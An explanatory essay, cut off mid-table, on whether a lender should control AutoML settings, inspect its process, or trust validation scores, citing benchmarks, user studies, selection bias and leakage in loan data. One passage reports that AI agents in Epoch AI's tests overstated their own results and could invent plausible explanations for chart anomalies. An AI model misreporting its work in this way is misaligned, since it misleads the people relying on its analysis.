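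The choice of view affects whether anyone catches the problem with the late-fee column. A test on the lender's existing table would miss it. The code would show that the model uses late fees, but only if someone read it. A loan officer would probably spot the problem within minutes, and so would anyone who saw late fees at the top of a ten-line scorecard.

Other cases favour the automatic search. Loan officers might believe that self-employed people are bad risks and steer the search accordingly, even if the records show they repay as often as anyone else. A ten-line scorecard might also leave out a combination of income, loan amount and job history that helped the ensemble predict repayment.

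The lender could combine much of this advice by asking loan officers about the columns, letting software search for a good scorecard, saving the code and testing the result on fresh loans. It would still have to choose between the models that scored 0.853 and 0.845, and that choice depends on four questions.

One disagreement is whether user control improves accuracy. Lindauer and colleagues expect people's knowledge to produce better models, Rudin expects restrictions to reduce accuracy only slightly, and supporters of hands-free AutoML expect a systematic search to do at least as well as an expert. Comparisons on the same data can test all three expectations.

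Another open question is whether seeing the process improves users' judgement. Das and colleagues assume that users who can see the pipelines will understand and correct them, but the researcher who saw everything understood little, which suggests otherwise. Answering the question requires observing what users do with the information, including whether they reject bad models.

Letting the service choose makes sense only if a good score is enough to justify using a model. When a model screens applicants, for example, its score may be a poor guide to how well it will perform on next year's applicants, and two models with the same score may reject different people.

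The lender may also have to justify its choice to others. A refused applicant will want to know why, and a bank examiner may ask how the lender came to use its model. The lender can explain the refusal with a scorecard, but to answer the examiner it needs a record of the search.

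## Whether more user control produces better models

By 2017 companies were selling machine learning services with anything from no settings to dozens, so researchers could measure how the settings affected model quality. *Complexity vs. Performance* (Yao, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) compared six services. Google's service and one called ABM took a table of data and offered no settings. Amazon's let the user tune a single algorithm. Microsoft's offered the most control, with a choice of columns, algorithms and hyperparameters. The researchers also ran scikit-learn, a free library, on their own computers as an example of full control.

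They collected 119 datasets with yes-or-no targets, ranging from 15 rows to about 245,000, and kept 30% of each for testing. They filled in missing values themselves because none of the services cleaned data. They then trained models with every combination of the settings they chose to cover, which took more than 1.7 million measurements for Microsoft's service alone.

In the table below, the default score is the average F1 score before anyone changes a setting. The best score uses whichever settings did best on each dataset.

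| Product | What the user could choose | Default score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | Nothing | 0.694 | 0.694 |
| Google | Nothing | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Amazon | Hyperparameters | 0.748 | 0.761 |
| BigML | Algorithm, hyperparameters | 0.688 | 0.789 |
| PredictionIO | Algorithm, hyperparameters | 0.672 | 0.828 |
| Microsoft | Columns, algorithm, hyperparameters | 0.655 | 0.837 |
| scikit-learn | Columns, algorithm, hyperparameters | 0.672 | 0.839 |

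Of the six services, Microsoft's scored lowest with default settings and highest with good ones. Bad settings also lowered its scores the most. When the researchers applied a single Microsoft configuration to all the datasets, the average score ranged from 0.49 to 0.75 across configurations. The worst configuration scored about 0.17 below the default, and the best scored about 0.10 above it. The rest of the improvement over the default came from choosing different settings for each dataset.

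Changing only the algorithm raised scores the most, by 14.6% on average, compared with 6.1% for selecting and rescaling columns and 3.4% for tuning hyperparameters. Users could get most of this benefit with little expertise. Trying three of Microsoft's algorithms at random and keeping the best gave an average score of 0.76, 5% below the result of trying all eight.

These gains are probably overstated, because Yao and colleagues picked the best settings by their scores on the test data. If 100 equally good models each had an independent measurement error of about 0.02, the top scorer would appear about 0.05 better than it was. Real models make similar mistakes to one another, so the effect would be smaller. But it grows with the number of settings tried, so it favours Microsoft's service over Google's, which had only one attempt per dataset.

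### How the researchers inferred the hidden algorithms

Google and ABM did not reveal which algorithms they used, so Yao and colleagues built two small datasets to find out. In one, the two classes formed rings, one inside the other, which no straight line can separate. In the other, a straight line separated the classes well. After training each service on both datasets, they requested predictions for a grid of 10,000 points and plotted where the predicted class changed.

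Google's boundary was a circle on the first table and a straight line on the second. ABM's boundary on the first table was a rectangle, which suggests decision trees, because each split in a tree usually uses one column. Both services evidently adapted their method to the data. Amazon's documentation named only logistic regression, which normally produces a straight boundary, but Amazon's boundary on the first table was not straight.

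The researchers then trained a model to recognise, from a service's predictions, whether a linear or non-linear algorithm had produced them. This worked reliably on 64 of the 119 datasets. Google appeared to use a linear algorithm on 39 of those 64, and ABM appeared to use one on 44. The better of a logistic regression and a decision tree, both trained with default settings, beat Google on 43 of the 64 datasets and ABM on 48.

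This describes the services as they were between October 2016 and February 2017. Autopilot now tries several algorithms on every table, so the lender automatically gets much of the benefit that users then got from choosing an algorithm themselves.

### Later comparisons

In *How good are machine learning clouds?* (2024), Jiang, Wei and colleagues tested newer services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in 2021. They gave each service up to three hours per dataset and entered some of the resulting models in past prediction contests on the website Kaggle. On three datasets they examined more closely, the services often ranked between 50% and 80% of the way down the leaderboard, behind at least half the entrants.

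The same team had tested Microsoft's older service about five years earlier by running each of its algorithms with every listed combination of hyperparameters. This often produced better models than the automatic services did in 2021. But the older test allowed up to 24 hours per algorithm, and trying every combination on a list takes no special knowledge, so the result is better evidence that a longer search improves models than that human judgement does.

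Das and colleagues also compared automated search with an untuned XGBoost model on 176 tables. Autopilot's error was 10.8% lower on average than the untuned model's, which would turn an error of 0.200 into about 0.178. Auto-sklearn's was 15.2% lower when it built ensembles, although the margins of error overlap. The average Autopilot job took 3.4 hours, compared with 20 seconds for the XGBoost run. Nobody adjusted anything by hand, so the comparison is no evidence that a user with more control would have done better.

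The AutoML Benchmark (Gijsbers and colleagues, 2024) covered 104 datasets and allowed up to four hours for tuning. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the datasets in this and 12 other benchmarks and kept only 15 of the 104. They wanted distinct, realistic prediction tasks in which a random split made sense, so a rejected dataset was not necessarily faulty. But a ranking based on all 104 may still be a poor guide to a task like the lender's.

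### What tuning is worth now

TabArena is a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. For the first version, Erickson and colleagues chose 51 of 1,053 datasets and tested 16 kinds of model. They ran most kinds with default settings, then with the best of about 200 random settings, and finally as an ensemble of models with different settings. Two members of the team work at AWS, and several helped develop models that TabArena ranks.

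The benchmark uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one model's rating is d points higher than another's, the expected share of datasets on which it wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Model | Default | Tuned | Tuned and ensembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,450 | 1,532 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 1,229 | 1,409 | 1,446 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,475 | 1,489 |
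| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,349 | 1,569 |

Tuning gives LightGBM 244 more points, so the tuned version should beat the default on about 80% of datasets. CatBoost gains only 43 points, so its tuned version should win on about 56%. Untuned CatBoost is nearly as good as tuned LightGBM, so a user who picks the right package can skip most of the tuning. In any case, software found the tuned settings by trying them at random.

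Elo ratings count wins but ignore their size, which can be tiny. On GiveMeSomeCredit, a TabArena dataset from a Kaggle contest about borrowers, LightGBM's area under the ROC curve was 0.865 with default settings, 0.866 after tuning and 0.867 as an ensemble. Among 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repaid, tuning would put one more pair in the right order. AutoGluon, the library behind Autopilot's ensembling mode, also scored 0.867 without anyone choosing its settings. Logistic regression scored 0.841, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the tuning.

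Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, need even less tuning. Each is a neural network that its developers have already trained on a huge number of tables, often artificial ones. The lender gives the network past loans with their outcomes, along with the new applicants. The network uses the past loans as examples to predict the new outcomes, without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and in its basic form the lender has no hyperparameters to search.

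Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* describes how quickly foundation models for tabular data have improved. In 2025, TabPFN v2 took 2.8 seconds to beat ensembles tuned for four hours, on tables of up to 10,000 rows. In 2026, foundation models held the top four places for single models on TabArena's leaderboard. AIMultiple, an analyst firm, tested newer ones on 19 datasets and found no significant difference among the top five. Its ranking also puts XGBoost below logistic regression, a surprising result that calls for some caution about the older models' scores.

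*Beyond IID* (2026) compared untuned foundation models with older models that had been tuned and ensembled, using BeyondArena, a harder and more varied set of 142 datasets. Foundation models were significantly better on half of the datasets and matched the best older model on another 20%. They did worse on tables with more than 100,000 rows and on grouped data, where a model has to make predictions for groups it has never seen, such as customers of a new branch. Some members of the team develop foundation models, which makes their report of these weaknesses more credible.

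With 20,000 loans, the lender is well within the range where foundation models do best, unless it plans to lend through new branches or in new countries. It would therefore gain little from setting tree depths by hand. Choosing a different tool could help more, because none of the eight algorithms in Autopilot's ensembling mode is a foundation model. However, foundation models still need a lot of computing power to make predictions.

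### Where people's knowledge still helps

Users can improve a model more by changing the data than by tuning hyperparameters. In their older tests, Jiang and colleagues gave Microsoft's service the columns that successful Kaggle entrants had built, often by combining or transforming the original ones. On one dataset this raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the algorithm, and moved the models up 97 to 398 places in a field of 625. Tuning hyperparameters on that dataset added 0.01 or less for six of the seven algorithms with results.

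A useful new column for the lender might be the monthly repayment divided by monthly income. Boosted trees can approximate this ratio from the two original columns, but they need many splits. An analyst who knows that loan officers look at the ratio can add it directly.

Hand-built columns do not always help. On another dataset, the winners' columns lowered the scores of three of the six algorithms that had results. The winners were the best of hundreds of teams, so the lender's own analyst would probably add less than they did.

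Sun and colleagues interviewed 19 users of AutoML tools and found that eight had worked around limited customisation, four of them by adding knowledge of their field to the tools. The interviews took place by video between May and July 2022 and lasted 45 minutes on average. Four researchers sorted the answers into themes.

The study did not measure whether these workarounds improved accuracy. Most participants had technical jobs, more than half had been recruited by word of mouth, and ten used only their employers' internal tools. Only one participant worked in finance. The interviews show that experienced users want this control, but are weak evidence that a lender with no programmers would benefit from it.

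Users can also apply their knowledge of the business when choosing how to split the data. For data with dates or groups, *Beyond IID* found that tuning on splits that matched the real task gave better models on average than tuning on random splits. This supports using the lender's latest year of loans as Autopilot's validation file.

Intuition about how to process data can be wrong, however. *Beyond IID* also compared two ways of turning text into numbers. A modern language model worked better for short entries, but an older method based on word counts usually did better when entries averaged more than 50 characters. If the lender wants to use its loan officers' notes, it should test both methods.

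Benchmarks probably understate the value of human knowledge because experts have already prepared the data. Erickson and colleagues rejected datasets with leaks they could not undo, so a column like the lender's late fees should not have reached the models. *Beyond IID* used AI agents to help select and prepare datasets, with limited success, and checked all the results by hand. Agents may have improved since June, but the lender should still expect to check its own columns.

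The same is true of the target. The lender could define default as one missed payment or as a loan that lost money. A model trained on the first definition might score 0.88 and one trained on the second 0.82, yet the second model could be more profitable if many people who miss a payment later catch up. The two scores measure success at different tasks, so a search cannot use them to choose the target.

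### The accuracy cost of readable models

Rudin's advice to search only among readable models is also a form of control, and TabArena gives some idea of its cost. The benchmark includes explainable boosting machines, which predict by adding up a separate contribution from each column and from some pairs of columns:

log-odds of default = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(loan amount) + … + g(income, loan amount) + …

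The software learns each f from the data, and staff can view it as a curve on a chart. The curve for income might show that risk falls steeply up to $40,000 a year and hardly changes after that.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve on five of TabArena's datasets. The first two score columns are for tuned models, and the last is the highest score any method achieved.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Explainable boosting machine | Best of all methods |
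|---|---|---|---|
| GiveMeSomeCredit | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| E-commerce shipping | 0.721 | 0.743 | 0.744 |
| HR analytics, job changes | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.805 |
| Bank customer churn | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| Amazon employee access | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |

On the loan data, the readable model scores only 0.002 lower, a difference the lender probably couldn't detect with 3,000 test loans. On a dataset called Is-this-a-good-customer, an untuned explainable boosting machine scored 0.751, the highest of any method. But the gap can be much larger, as it is on the Amazon data. Across all 51 datasets, the best method's error was on average 14.4% lower than that of ensembled explainable boosting machines and 8.3% lower than that of ensembled LightGBM. The newest foundation models may have widened the gap since.

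This supports Rudin's claim for data like the lender's, though TabArena averages eight versions of each model, and a single version that staff could read might do slightly worse. A model with 39 curves, plus charts for pairs of columns, is also much harder to understand than a ten-line scorecard. TabArena did not test scorecards, but logistic regression, which is closer to one, lost 0.026 on the loan data. A scorecard that divided income and other columns into sensible bands might recover some of that.

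Explainable boosting machines are not among Autopilot's algorithms either, but the open-source package InterpretML includes them.

### An experiment on today's services

None of these studies gave some users more control than others and then compared their models. An experiment could do this by randomly assigning analysts of similar experience to three groups. The first would run a service's default job. The second could change any of the service's settings, and the third could also edit the columns and the target. Every group would work on the same raw tables and could question someone who knew the business.

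All three groups should have the same total computing time, so that the researchers don't mistake the benefit of a longer search for better judgement. Each analyst would submit one model before the researchers opened a test set from a later period, which avoids the problem with Yao and colleagues' best scores. Some tables should contain a leaked column, such as late fees. Because the third group could change the target, the researchers would need to compare the models by a common result, such as the money each would have made on the later loans. They should also test an untuned foundation model, since it might outperform the models from all three groups.

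If the second group did no better than the first, the settings would be of little use to most users. If the third group did better than both, the benefit would come from what people know about the data.

The experiment would need to be fairly large. Suppose the researchers also compared areas under the ROC curve on the tables where nobody changed the target, and the gap between two groups varied across tables with a standard deviation of 0.03. They would need about 70 tables to have an 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gain of 0.002, like the one from tuning and ensembling LightGBM on GiveMeSomeCredit, would take nearly 1,800 tables, more than 12 times as many as BeyondArena has.

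## Whether seeing the process improves users' judgement

A lender that never changes a setting still has to decide whether to use the model Autopilot returns. Seeing how the service built the model might help it decide, but most studies have measured how users felt about a service rather than whether they decided well.

Extra information could increase the lender's trust, meaning their willingness to act on the service's results. It could improve their understanding, for example of which algorithms the search tried. It could also make them better at accepting models that will work on next year's applicants and rejecting those that won't. Greater trust is useful only if the model is good. If the model relies on late fees, a chart that reassures the lender makes a bad decision more likely.

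### Trust and the decision to deploy

Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, showed 20 students with machine learning experience screenshots of a commercial IBM tool that had built four pipelines for approving loans, using more than 35 inputs. Every student reviewed both a basic packet, which included performance scores, a confusion matrix and a chart of the most important inputs, and a fuller packet with one addition. For ten students the addition was a set of charts showing the spread of values in each column, and for the other ten it was a diagram of how the software created new columns.

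With the fuller packet, students' average trust rose from 3.2 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and their ratings of their own understanding from 3.6 to 4.0. Of the 20 students, 3 would have deployed a pipeline after reading the basic packet and 16 after reading the fuller one. The charts and the diagram had similar effects.

The students changed their minds even though both packets described the same four pipelines. The study did not test whether deploying the pipelines was the right decision. With the additions, 13 more students decided to deploy them, which was correct if the pipelines were sound but wrong if they had a hidden fault. Students who saw both packets may also have guessed the purpose of the study and rated the fuller packet more generously.

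The same students ranked 27 kinds of information by how much each mattered for trust. Performance scores came first. Column meanings came fourth, which is encouraging because a user needs them to spot a problem like the late-fee column. But information about how the software had split the data came 24th, even though a bad split can make the performance scores meaningless.

Trust in a service can also differ from confidence in the model it produces. In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) gave 30 professional data scientists up to 30 minutes to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients. Half used AutoDS, a prototype with a diagram of the search, a leaderboard and notebooks of generated code, while the other half wrote their own Python.

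| | Using AutoDS | Writing code |
|---|---|---|
| People | 15 | 15 |
| People who made a mistake | 0 | 7 |
| Average area under the ROC curve, without mistaken entries | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Confidence in their own final model, out of 5 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Common mistakes were forgetting to split the data and reporting the wrong measure. The group that wrote code was more confident on average, even though nearly half of its members had made a mistake. The AutoDS users' trust in this kind of tool rose from 2.7 to 3.5, and all 15 wanted to use one at work. Their low confidence in their models may have been sensible, since a dataset of 303 patients is small for a medical model.

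The experiment changed both automation and visibility, so it cannot show how much the diagram and code contributed. Wang and colleagues found that AutoDS users who examined more pipelines ended up with higher-scoring models. But that analysis used 11 factors to explain the scores of 15 people, so the link could easily be due to chance. Of the seven people who edited the code, two improved their scores, two submitted slightly worse models and three went back to the original.

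### Understanding what the charts show

In *AutoAIViz*, Weidele, Weisz and colleagues (2019) tested a chart of the search that draws each pipeline as a line crossing vertical scales for its processing steps and scores. Ten professional data scientists used it to answer 17 questions. Their average rating of their own understanding rose from 2.4 to 3.6 out of 5. Their average trust rating rose from 2.7 to 3.3, but with ten people that increase could be due to chance.

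The ten participants answered 149 of the 170 questions correctly, though most questions only required finding a fact on the screen, such as the number of pipelines. One question asked them to choose the best pipeline, and the researchers accepted any answer because they considered it a matter of opinion. Four people chose the top of the leaderboard. Five preferred a slightly less accurate pipeline that was faster and treated different groups more equally. The tenth could read the chart but chose a pipeline that no lender could use. It showed no disparity between groups, but its area under the ROC curve was 0.500, no better than random guessing.

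*ATMSeer* (2019) describes a tool that lets users inspect a search by algorithm and hyperparameter and change it as it runs. Thirteen graduate students, all new to AutoML, used it to choose a model for a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. They then answered factual questions about a search on other data, and 99 of their 104 answers were correct. Eleven of the 13 were confident in the model they had chosen, but the researchers did not check whether that confidence was justified. They also did not include a comparison group, because they thought comparing their tool with a plainer one would be unfair.

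The same paper has better evidence that experts can use what they see. One expert noticed that the search had tried a promising algorithm only three times and told the software to concentrate on it. The expert would normally have used about 0.3 for one setting, but learned from the charts that it seemed to work best between 0.7 and 1. After 210 models the expert had reached an F1 score of 0.922, while none of 20 automatic searches of 250 models each reached 0.92. This result comes from one expert working on one artificial dataset.

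Charts that explain a finished model can be hard to understand. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience about a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Some saw SHAP charts, and others saw charts of InterpretML's readable models. Depending on the chart, only 2% to 6% could accurately explain what its score axis meant. About half did not understand the axis at all, and many of them thought it showed the model's predictions.

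People who saw the readable models interpreted the charts more accurately, and with less mental effort, than those who saw SHAP explanations. This supports Rudin's preference for such models, although most people in both groups still understood poorly what the numbers meant.

*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), a smaller study, was more encouraging. Most of its ten practitioners successfully used an explanation tool to answer questions, despite struggling with some of the background concepts. The paper stresses that good tutorials matter even for experienced people. But Kaur and colleagues had also provided tutorials, so the lender's staff may also need to practise on examples with known answers before they rely on a chart.

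### Noticing that something is wrong

Kaur and colleagues also tested whether explanation tools help people find faults. They set up six issues, either by planting problems in the income data or by asking about known weaknesses, and watched 11 data scientists use SHAP or InterpretML. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or for asking for more tests. Even so, they identified only 2.5 of the six issues on average, while rating their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

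For one of the planted problems, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age. This created a large spike at 38 in the model's predictions, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant who accepted it said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The lender could face the same problem if a pipeline fills blank incomes with the average. If most of the blanks belong to self-employed borrowers, the chart for income might have a spike or dip that reflects their risk and has little to do with income.

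In the survey, the researchers gave about half the participants false charts, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as those who saw the true charts did. About two-thirds of all participants rated it favourably. People with more machine learning experience tended to give lower ratings. One sceptic asked whether having marital status as the top predictor meant approving loans for married people but not for single people.

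A readable model may even make some mistakes harder to catch. For *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which a total of 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the first, everyone who had a model saw the same apartments and predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether people could see its formula.

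People who saw a two-input formula understood the model better in the sense that they were better at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow its predictions more closely when doing so would have helped them. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. People who could see a formula were less likely to correct these predictions than people who could not.

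People probably missed the odd layouts because the formula gave them too much to look at. In a later experiment, the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared for participants who also saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. In another, people estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction, and those who could see a formula corrected the mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. Judging apartment prices is different from deciding whether to deploy a loan model, but both remedies would be easy for the lender to try. Its staff could write down which inputs they expect to matter before opening the report, and software could flag unusual applicants.

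Newer research suggests that experience changes the kinds of mistakes people make. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 11 novice and 12 expert data scientists use SHAP charts to explore data on Titanic passengers. The novices examined the charts closely but tended to treat them as the truth. One remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, then thought a single passenger's case agreed with it. Women actually survived far more often.

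The experts checked SHAP against their own knowledge and code but often dismissed it. Several blamed SHAP for oddities that came from the data or the model, and only two correctly told these causes apart. On ten questions about the model, the novices averaged 80.9% and the experts 74.2%. With groups this small, the gap could easily be chance. Even the novices were data scientists, and most participants had graduate degrees, so the lender's staff would probably find the charts harder.

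All these studies tested charts, code or formulas, whereas an AI agent can explain a model in words. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study complained that the tool offered a visualisation but no interpretation. An agent could supply the interpretation, so the user would not risk misreading a chart. But an agent could also invent a convincing reason for a spike at age 38, just as a user might. In Epoch AI's tests, agents overstated their own results, so the lender should ask for evidence it can check, such as how many borrowers the spike is based on.

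### When postcode is the strongest input

Suppose the explanation report ranks postcode above income and loan amount. A novice at the lender might conclude that where people live causes them to default, which seems plausible because some areas are poorer than others. The novice might then approve the model, or even suggest that the lender stop advertising in certain areas. Another novice might find the result unfair, delete the postcode column, retrain the model and assume the problem is gone. But the name of the branch that handled the loan could contain much of the same information.

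The chart supports only the narrower conclusion that the model relies heavily on postcode. A credit analyst would want to know why, and could investigate several possible reasons:

| Possible reason | What the analyst could check | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Some areas really are riskier | Whether the same postcodes had high default rates every year | Keep the column if it is fair and lawful to use |
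| The model has memorised chance patterns | How many loans each postcode has, and whether the model does better without the column | Group postcodes into regions, or remove them |
| Postcode stands in for a broker who brought in bad loans | Default rates for each broker within the same area | Replace postcode with a column for the broker |
| Postcode stands in for ethnicity | Whether similar applicants from different ethnic groups get different predictions | Reject the model and take legal advice |

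The second reason is easy to underestimate. If the lender's 20,000 loans are spread evenly over 2,000 postcodes, each postcode has ten. With an overall default rate of 10%, about 140 postcodes would have three or more defaults by chance if every area were equally risky. A model could learn to treat those 140 as high-risk, and postcode would then rank high on the chart without helping to predict new defaults.

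The analyst could train the model on loans from 2021 to 2024, with and without postcodes, and test both versions on loans from 2025. If the area under the ROC curve were 0.838 with postcodes and 0.846 without them, the analyst should reject the original model. If postcodes improve the result and the same areas are risky every year, the high ranking alone is not a reason to reject the model, though the lender would still need to check whether the model was fair.

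A credit analyst can also get this wrong. An analyst who believes income always matters most might decide the chart is broken and ignore a real problem. Another might reject a sound model just because postcode looks suspicious. Naqvi and colleagues suggest that teams record each person's interpretation separately before discussing it. At the lender, this would stop a confident analyst from dismissing a detail that only the novice had noticed.

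### How to measure correct rejection

A better experiment would ask people to accept or reject models whose quality the researchers already know. The researchers could build pairs of loan models with similar validation scores, one sound and one with a planted fault, such as a late-fee column, average incomes assigned to self-employed borrowers, or memorised postcodes. Before the experiment, they would test every model on later loans, using only information available on the day of application, to confirm which ones a lender should reject.

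They would then randomly assign participants to see different information about the same models. One group would get only the validation score, another would also get charts, a third would get the charts and the code, and a fourth could question an agent. A fifth should be free to run its own checks, because some of the AutoML users Sun and colleagues interviewed already validate results by hand. Participants would include loan officers as well as data scientists.

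The main result would be the share of sound models that people accept minus the share of flawed models that they accept. Some invented results show why the experiment needs both kinds of model:

| Information | Sound models accepted | Flawed models accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Charts that reassure people | 85% | 85% | 0 points |
| Charts that help people judge | 85% | 30% | 55 points |

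Both sets of charts make people more willing to deploy a sound model, but only the second set helps them tell good models from bad. Drozdal and colleagues found that the number of students willing to deploy a model rose from 3 to 16, but either kind of information could have caused that increase.

The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. If a flawed model misses 50 more defaulters a year than the sound one, accepting it costs the lender $250,000 in defaults. Rejecting the sound model might waste only a few weeks' work. The researchers should therefore report acceptance rates for both flawed and sound models, so that a lender can weigh the two mistakes by its own likely losses.

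Participants should also have to name the fault when they reject a model. Otherwise, someone who distrusts every model would seem good at finding bad ones. People who expect half the models to be faulty will look harder than they would at work, so the researchers should not reveal how many are flawed and could vary the proportion between groups.

Researchers also need to check that remote participants are making the judgements themselves. Naqvi and colleagues had to change how they recruited people after finding that most of their first volunteers knew less than expected from their test scores and were using generative AI during the study. A new experiment could ban AI assistants in most groups and record every conversation in the group that has an agent.

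The experiment would also need many more people than the AutoML studies had. Suppose each participant judges one flawed model, and charts raise the share who reject it from 50% to 65%. The researchers would need about 170 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

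## Whether a good validation score is enough

A validation score can be too high, can depend on information the lender won't have when it uses the model, and can hide differences between models that matter a great deal to applicants. These problems weaken an argument that supporters of hands-free AutoML could make, that the lender does not need to judge charts or code if the model scores well, although the evidence that people misread charts makes this argument more attractive. Extra testing solves some of the problems with little effort and others only slowly or in part.

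### Picking the luckiest candidate

Imagine that Autopilot trains 100 candidates that are equally good, each of which would be right about 85% of applicants in the long run. Their scores on 4,000 validation loans will still differ, because each candidate is a little lucky or unlucky with those particular loans. The leaderboard puts the luckiest one first, so the winner's score is probably too high. A simple approximation gives the size of this excess, or optimism:

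optimism = standard error × √(1 − ρ) × E(n)

The standard error is the typical amount of luck in one candidate's score. For 85% accuracy on 4,000 loans, it is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 4,000), or about 0.56 percentage points. E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables, which is about 1.54 for 10 candidates and 2.51 for 100. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the candidates' errors. It matters because luck shared by all the candidates doesn't change which one scores highest. For example, if the validation loans happen to include many easy cases, all 100 scores go up and the ranking stays the same.

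| Equally good candidates | Optimism if errors are independent | Optimism if the correlation is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 points | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 0.45 points |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic, since the candidates learn from the same loans and tend to misjudge the same borrowers. Optimism also shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the rest, because it would be chosen even without a lucky score.

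Half a point matters because the gaps on a leaderboard are often no bigger. With 400 defaulters among the validation loans, the standard error of an area under the ROC curve near 0.85 is about 0.012. If ten equally good candidates have scores with a correlation of 0.9, the highest-scoring one would look about 0.006 better than it is. In the earlier example, the ensemble scored 0.853 and the ten-line scorecard scored 0.845. If the ensemble was the best of ten and the lender built only one scorecard, most of that 0.008 lead could be luck.

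Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two ways of estimating a model's error on 13 datasets. In the first, they chose the model's settings using all the data and then estimated its error by cross-validation. In the second, they chose the settings afresh within each fold, so that the test cases had no influence on the choice. The first method gave a lower error estimate on every dataset, by 0.22 points on the German credit data and 1.19 points on a small breast cancer dataset. Cawley and Talbot point out that such differences are often as large as those between learning algorithms.

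Too much searching can also produce a worse model. Cawley and Talbot tuned a model on 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases each. The average validation error kept falling, but after 30 to 40 steps the average error on new cases began to rise, because the search had started to fit the quirks of each sample. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), Schneider, Bischl and Feurer looked for the same pattern in tuning runs from seven earlier studies. They set aside the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had hardly improved the model on test data. In about 60% of the remaining runs, the final choice did as well on test data as any setting that had held the best validation score earlier in the run. In about 10%, it did worse than the default or the first setting tried.

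The lender's risk is probably lower than these figures suggest. Schneider and colleagues examined one of the studies in detail and found that larger datasets and repeated cross-validation both reduced the problem. The largest dataset in that study had 5,000 cases. They also cite research on Kaggle contests that found little sign of substantial overfitting, even though entrants had scored their models against the same public test data many times.

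The lender can best address worries about lucky winners by scoring only the winner on the untouched test set of 3,000 loans. No other candidate competes on those loans, so the score has no upward bias, and the lender doesn't need to know how many trials the service ran. The score is still imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.65 points, so a measured accuracy of 85% could easily mean a true accuracy of 84% or 86%.

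The remedy works only if the lender does not use the test set to choose a model. If it scores all ten candidates on the 3,000 test loans and picks the best, those loans become a second validation set. According to *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026), pipelines from automated systems such as Auto-sklearn can still reuse a test set or benefit from a hand-picked random seed.

A single test score also cannot show whether the search passed over a better model. The lender can at least check whether the search improved on an untuned model by scoring one on the same loans. Comparing two models instead of one adds only about 0.1 points of optimism at a correlation of 0.9.

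### Columns that contain the answer

An untouched test set does nothing about the late-fee column, because the old loans in it already have their late fees filled in.

Leakage is common even among researchers. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, found reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. By May 2024, a running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. These totals don't show what share of all papers have the problem, because they count only errors that somebody looked for and published.

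Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. Once they corrected the errors, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three, and in the fourth their lead in area under the curve fell from 0.14 to 0.01. A leak can therefore change which model scores highest, as well as inflate its score. The lender's search might reject a readable model because an ensemble makes better use of the late fees.

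Loan data is especially prone to leakage because lenders keep adding to a borrower's record after the loan starts. In *PaMIR* (2026), Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues at zypl.ai, a credit-AI company, built a benchmark from 19 public datasets on defaults. One of their sources, which covers loans from Estonia, Finland and Spain, had 31 columns of information that the lender could not have had when it scored the application. They tried a simple automatic rule that removes any column with an area under the curve above 0.95 on its own, and it caught one of the 31. The other 30 together predicted default perfectly, with a score of 1.000, while the 46 columns known at application reached 0.768.

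A perfect score would make most people suspicious. Leakage is probably more dangerous when someone has removed the columns that obviously leak the target but missed two or three that leak it weakly, because the score then rises from, say, 0.77 to a believable 0.85.

A loan officer would miss some leaks too. In a dataset of American small-business loans, Liashkov and colleagues found that the length of the loan in months revealed whether the borrower had defaulted. When the length was a multiple of 12, 3.6% of borrowers had defaulted, compared with 87.7% otherwise. This is probably because loans that ran their full term show a whole number of years, while the others show when they ended. The column's name, however, would suggest a length that the lender knew from the start.

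Other leaks come from processing the data in the wrong order. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) reports 600 comparisons between a leaky pipeline and a clean one on the same data split. The table gives the average rise in the area under the curve, in points of 0.01.

| Mistake | False gain |
|---|---|
| Replacing each category with its average outcome, calculated on all the data | 2.4 points |
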